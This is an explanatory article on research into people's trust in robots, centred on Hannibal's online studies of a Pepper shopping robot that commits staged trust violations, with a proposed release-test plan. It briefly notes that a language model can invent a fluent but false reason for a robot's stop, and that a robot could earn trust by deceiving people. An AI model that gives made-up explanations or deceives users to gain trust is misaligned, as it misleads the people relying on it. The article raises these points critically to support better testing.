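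This example uses a deliberately plain question. *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (2025), which presents a dataset of user questions, found that novices are more likely than experienced users to ask about simple facts, such as what the robot did or the current state of its surroundings.

People can only ask about limits that occur to them. A visitor may think to ask about steps but not about whether the robot can detect glass, so it would be sensible to have the robot warn people of serious hazards without being asked. Its answers also have to be true. If a robot uses a language model to explain why it stopped, the model can produce a fluent reason unrelated to the actual cause, so engineers would need to base the answers on the robot's sensor data and records.

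### Do explanations increase trust?

Even a true explanation may do little for trust. In *The challenge of understanding explanations for user trust in AI*, a paper for the INTERACT 2025 conference, Hannibal and Bauer (2026) tested explanations in an online experiment with JobMatcher, a mock-up of an algorithm that matches people with jobs. The job match contained a trust violation, something that went against what a user could reasonably expect. Different groups received different explanations of it, and the researchers collected quantitative and qualitative data. The explanations had only a limited effect on trust in the algorithm or understanding of the match.

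An experiment in *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) had a more encouraging result. Participants looked at visualisations of how an AI system had reached its decisions, and they rated their understanding and trust higher when a language model added a written explanation. The analysis linked the increase in trust to the increase in perceived understanding. But these ratings could reflect the false certainty that Wagner and Robinette warn about. Also, Hannibal and Bauer were explaining a trust violation, which may be harder.

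A further weakness of such ratings is one that Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) criticise in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*: researchers collect overall trust ratings without relating them to objective evidence of performance. They ran an online study of an AI system that classifies skin lesions, in which 418 people in the UK each worked through 15 cases. The design separates the effect of people's prior expectations from the effect of the performance they then experience. A team could do something similar with a robot by telling only some users about a limit before all of them see the robot at work.

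The JobMatcher result is weak evidence of how a spoken explanation from a robot would work, because a job seeker can read an explanation twice, whereas someone in a robot's path may have only a few seconds to understand it. Hannibal and Bauer's point about measuring trust is more relevant to robots that appear to have agency. They argue that trust measures run into problems when people perceive an AI system as having a lot of agency or very little. They also want researchers to address the moral dimension of trust. For example, a job seeker might find an algorithm reliable and still think it treats people unfairly.

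Hannibal has also studied what people want to know about their data. The University of Salzburg lists her as a co-author of *Understanding Driver Expectations and Preferences Around Data Transparency in Vehicular Digital Twins* (2025), a questionnaire study led by Demir. A vehicular digital twin is a virtual copy of a car that uses data from the real one. Because the study is about data and not about what a machine can do, such as detect stairs, it is relevant mainly to robots that collect data about people. A care home resident, for instance, might ask what a robot's camera records and who can watch the recordings.

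## Testing a robot where its users are exposed

Someone who has been told what a robot can and cannot do may still trust it more than is warranted (overtrust) or less (undertrust). People who overtrust a robot may misuse it, and people who undertrust it may not use it even if it works well. Hannibal therefore says that researchers should aim for an appropriate level of trust, not simply the highest.

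Hannibal builds on Kok and Soh's (2020) distinction between trust and trustworthiness, which underlies her example of the airport robot. On security, she cites Miller and colleagues (2018), who used a social robot they controlled to pressure people. Some of those people gave away access to guarded spaces or shared sensitive information, which looks like a case of overtrust.

### Staging a situation

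Hannibal proposes scenario-based evaluation for the evaluation stage of engineering. The team describes or stages a situation with risk, uncertainty and an opportunity to be vulnerable, and then checks whether the robot's behaviour fosters or hinders trust.

In her own studies, the robot also does something wrong. Following the sociologist Guido Möllering, she assumes that people take trust for granted in everyday life until something disturbs it, so a researcher needs a trust violation to observe it. Asking about trust at the start might also have disturbed it by making people suspicious, so she did not measure it then. Without that baseline, nobody can tell how much trust the violation destroyed.

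Hannibal counts a robot's behaviour as fostering trust if the person dealing with the robot perceives it as trustworthy. A robot could meet that standard by deceiving people. A team that wants calibrated trust therefore has to add a check that Hannibal does not describe, comparing what people believe about the robot with what it did.

### Buying clothes from Pepper

Hannibal ran her first study with Astrid Weiss and Vicky Charisi of the European Commission, and they published it in 2021. They had planned for people to meet Pepper, a humanoid robot from SoftBank Robotics, but because of the pandemic they used an interactive online survey instead. Participants saw photographs of Pepper, which offered to help them buy clothes, and chose their replies from a list. Pepper then committed one of three small trust violations, tried to repair the damage and failed.

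Afterwards, participants filled in the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT), a questionnaire on which people rate a robot's competence and its moral qualities separately. They rated from 0 to 7 how reliable, capable, sincere and ethical the robot seemed, and could mark a word as not fitting a robot at all. The researchers had 98 valid responses.

| Scenario | What Pepper did | Responses | Reliable (mean) | Ethical (mean) |
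|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Left a promised discount out of the final price | 36 | 2.33 | 2.10 |
| Privacy | Suggested changing the gender on the customer's account because of the clothes chosen, then asked to use the answer for training | 30 | 3.44 | 3.92 |
| Transparency | Asked for irrelevant information, supposedly to improve its recommendations | 32 | 2.73 | 3.20 |

Pepper got its lowest ratings on every scale in the money scenario, when it miscalculated the price. The difference from the privacy scenario was statistically significant for reliability, ethics and overall moral trust, which combines the sincere and ethical scales. In the money scenario, 28 of the 36 participants thought the robot had not acted in their interest. Regardless of scenario, people who said they had felt vulnerable rated Pepper less reliable and less ethical than the others did.

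All the averages were below 4, which Hannibal and her colleagues take as a sign that the violations worked. But no group met a Pepper that behaved well, so people might have given low ratings to any robot that tried to sell them trousers on a web page.

The participants' comments help to explain the numbers. One found vulnerability less unpleasant with a robot than with a person, because "the robot may not notice my discomfort as a friend would". Another's complaint was with the shop. This participant disliked having to choose between two unwanted items and concluded, "It's obviously acting for the store, not me".

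Researchers often study trust through competitive games or emergencies, and they worry that research ethics committees will not let them expose anyone to enough risk. Hannibal argues from the study that a missing discount is enough to make people question their trust. This should encourage small companies, which can stage a shopping trip far more easily than an emergency. Her argument is less useful to a team whose robot could knock over a frail person, since irritation over a discount may be a poor guide to how people behave when they could get hurt.

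### Why people would go back

Between March and July 2021, Hannibal, Dobrosovestnova and Weiss repeated the privacy scenario, this time with videos of Pepper in front of a picture of a clothes shop. They collected 32 valid survey responses and interviewed 11 participants about a week later.

Seventeen people said they had felt vulnerable and 15 said they had not. Those who had felt vulnerable gave Pepper an average of 2.58 for reliability, compared with 4.46 from the others. The averages for ethics were 2.72 and 5.21, though only 14 people had a score on that scale.

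Many participants objected to the robot's assumptions more than to any loss of data. A non-binary participant had told Pepper their gender and was sad to hear that the chosen item did not match it. Another had wanted to buy something for a partner of a different gender. Others disliked having to pick an item when they wanted none, a problem caused partly by the survey's fixed choices. A robot that uses a current language model to converse could avoid that problem, but this would not make anyone's data safer.

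Even so, 7 of the 17 who had felt vulnerable said they would interact with the robot again in the same situation, as did 7 of the 23 who thought it had acted against their benefit. Some expected it to be useful or to improve, and others were curious. One would go back only to "test it and play around with it" and would do the shopping alone. *Tolerating Untrustworthy Robots* (Hannibal, Dobrosovestnova and Weiss, 2022) reports that participants considered usefulness and entertainment in this decision, but not the privacy breach. It concludes that people might tolerate an untrustworthy robot even when they feel vulnerable.

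Hannibal connects this with the privacy paradox, in which people say they care about privacy but give up personal information for a small reward. Researchers disagree about whether the paradox exists. In robot research she reviews, Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux found it in a survey but not in a later study in which people responded to short written scenarios.

Her result is weak evidence for the paradox, which concerns a gap between what people say and what they do, because her participants only said what they would do. Fewer than half of each group said they would go back. Pepper also asked for permission before reusing the information, so a participant could reasonably have decided that the breach did not matter much.

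The result still points to a risk of exploitation, since a shop could collect more data than customers would like and see no drop in visits because the robot is fun. Hannibal says that shopping robots can leave people open to exploitation if someone misuses their information. She does not give product teams a rule, but her distinction between trust and trustworthiness implies that they should not take continued use as proof that a robot deserves trust. Continued use may not even show that people trust the robot, as with the participant who only wanted to play with Pepper.

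Hannibal concludes that, for clothes shopping, developing trustworthy robots seems less important to successful interaction than researchers often assume. This may be true if success means that customers come back, but it is not a reason to protect them less.

### A test plan for a clothes shop

Suppose a chain of shops wants a robot to recommend clothes. In the plan below, testing in a real shop and comparing the robot with and without the breach are Hannibal's suggestions for future research. The rest is inferred from her work.

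The team should first check whether the robot can recommend clothes without knowing a customer's gender. If it can, the team should delete the question about gender. If the chain has a good reason to keep it, the team can invite customers to a shop and give each a test account and a voucher, so that they have something to lose. Some should get a task that makes the question awkward, such as buying a present for someone of another gender.

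The team assigns customers at random to a robot that only recommends clothes or to one that also offers to change the account and save the choice. Nobody mentions trust beforehand. The team keeps a record of everything the robot stores.

Afterwards, each customer says what they think the robot stored, who can see it and what could go wrong as a result. The team asks separately how the customer felt, and only then hands out the MDMT. At the end, the team tells customers what the robot actually stored and asks whether they would use it again.

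| Result that should stop the release | Reason |
|---|---|
| The robot changes or saves anything after a customer has refused, even once | The customer's refusal had no effect |
| Customers cannot finish their purchase without answering | They have not accepted the exposure voluntarily |
| Many customers believe the robot saved nothing when it did | They are trusting it by mistake |
| Non-binary customers, or any other group, fare much worse than the rest | A good average would hide the harm |
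| Many customers no longer want to use the robot once they know what it stored | Their willingness depended on not knowing |

The team should decide what counts as "many" and "much worse" before the test, when nobody is under pressure to defend a launch date. High trust ratings should not outweigh any of these results, and they make matters worse if customers are wrong about what the robot stores.

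### What did the questionnaires measure?

The plan separates exposure from feeling because Hannibal combines them. She defines vulnerability as openness to harm, but in her studies she measured it through negative emotions such as anger, fear and frustration. A customer may feel fine while a shop secretly sells their data, or may be furious while waiting safely for a slow robot.

The wording of the question seems to have affected the answers a good deal. In the first study, the researchers asked whether people had felt vulnerable, and 8 of the 30 in the privacy scenario said yes. Some participants had trouble with the word, so in the follow-up the researchers explained it as feeling uncomfortable or having any negative emotions, and 17 of 32 said yes to much the same breach. The change from photographs to videos may have contributed to the increase, but the new question also covered many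 feelings other than vulnerability.

The timing of the questions is another difficulty, because a precondition of trust must exist before anyone trusts, and the researchers asked about feelings after the robot had misbehaved. Its behaviour could have caused both the bad feelings and the low ratings.

Hannibal says that vulnerability is too abstract to study without translating it into something people can report. The pandemic also prevented her from observing participants or taking physiological measurements. These are fair reasons for using reported discomfort, but they don't make it a measure of exposure.

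Hannibal also points out that people who felt more vulnerable gave lower ratings, although one might expect them to trust more if people need trust because they are vulnerable. She answers that people must be vulnerable for trust to be relevant, but someone who feels vulnerable may deal with it in some way other than trusting. She adds that exploring this would take a completely new study.

The reply is logically sound, since a necessary condition need not be a sufficient one. But the low ratings then don't support her theory, because she could have accommodated high ratings just as easily. The people who did not feel vulnerable are harder to explain, because they gave the highest trust ratings, and by her guiding definition someone who is not vulnerable is not trusting at all. They may have been exposed without noticing, or the MDMT may measure what people think of a robot, which they can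 judge without trusting it with anything.

Participants could mark a word as "does not fit", and Hannibal treated those answers as missing data. Only 61 of the 98 participants in the first study had a score for moral trust, and only 12 of the 32 in the follow-up. If "does not fit" answers account for most of the missing scores, many participants thought that words such as "ethical" or "sincere" did not apply to Pepper. That would matter to a designer who expects interpersonal trust, because these participants may only be relying on the robot.

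No participant in either study met Pepper or stood to lose any money. One interviewee said that the question about gender would have been offensive in a real shop. Hannibal points out that ratings did not differ significantly between the photographs and the videos, and she suggests that being able to respond to the robot matters more than the type of image. This is somewhat reassuring for researchers who have to work online, but it doesn't show that people would rate a robot in the room the same way. She expects that meeting the robot in person would change the results, and she puts such a study first on her list of future work.

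### How this compares with other research

*A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues, 2024) combines 36 results from 21 studies published between 2011 and mid-2020, a period that ends too early to include Hannibal's. It sorts the studies by what made the user vulnerable: uncertainty about the robot's competence, a request for personal information, a game with money at stake, or a large robot close by.

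Each result compared trust under two conditions, such as a fitness instructor on a tablet and a robot instructor. After removing four extreme results, McKenna and colleagues found that the changes researchers tested raised trust by about a third of a standard deviation on average. When they analyzed each kind of vulnerability separately, only the studies of uncertain competence showed a significant effect, of about half a standard deviation. The effect in the four studies on personal information was about half as large and not significant.

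McKenna and colleagues conclude that research should focus on improving robots' performance where users are unsure how reliable a robot will be. This fits Hannibal's first study, in which ratings were lowest for a mistake in arithmetic. But the four categories did not differ significantly, so the analysis does not show that performance matters more than privacy. It also does not show that vulnerable people trust robots more or less than others, because most of the studies varied the robot rather than comparing exposed users with safe ones.

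Hannibal's studies look better when compared with usual practice in the field. *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (de Souza, Sousa and colleagues, 2025) reviews 34 articles, of which ten did not define trust and nine measured it with questions the researchers had written for their own study. Hannibal defines trust and uses an established questionnaire, though the questionnaire does not quite match her definition.

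Hannibal's studies share other weaknesses with the field. Gul, Turner and Fuentes (2025), in *Conventions and research challenges in considering trust with socially assistive robots*, reviewed research on older adults and found that most studies took place in laboratories and relied on self-reports. Many included only healthy participants, although people with disabilities may need the robots most. Hannibal recruited partly through mailing lists for researchers in human-computer interaction, and about a fifth of the participants in each of her studies were familiar with robots through their work. These participants may have been harder to alarm than ordinary shoppers, or quicker to notice a breach.

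Gul and colleagues recommend adding objective measures and testing robots in people's homes. But observed behaviour can also be misleading. In one study they describe, participants followed a robot's instructions partly because they were enthusiastic about the experiment and saw the robot as an extension of the researchers. A care home resident might likewise obey a robot because the nurse brought it in, so a team that counts how often residents comply should also ask them what they thought would happen if they refused.
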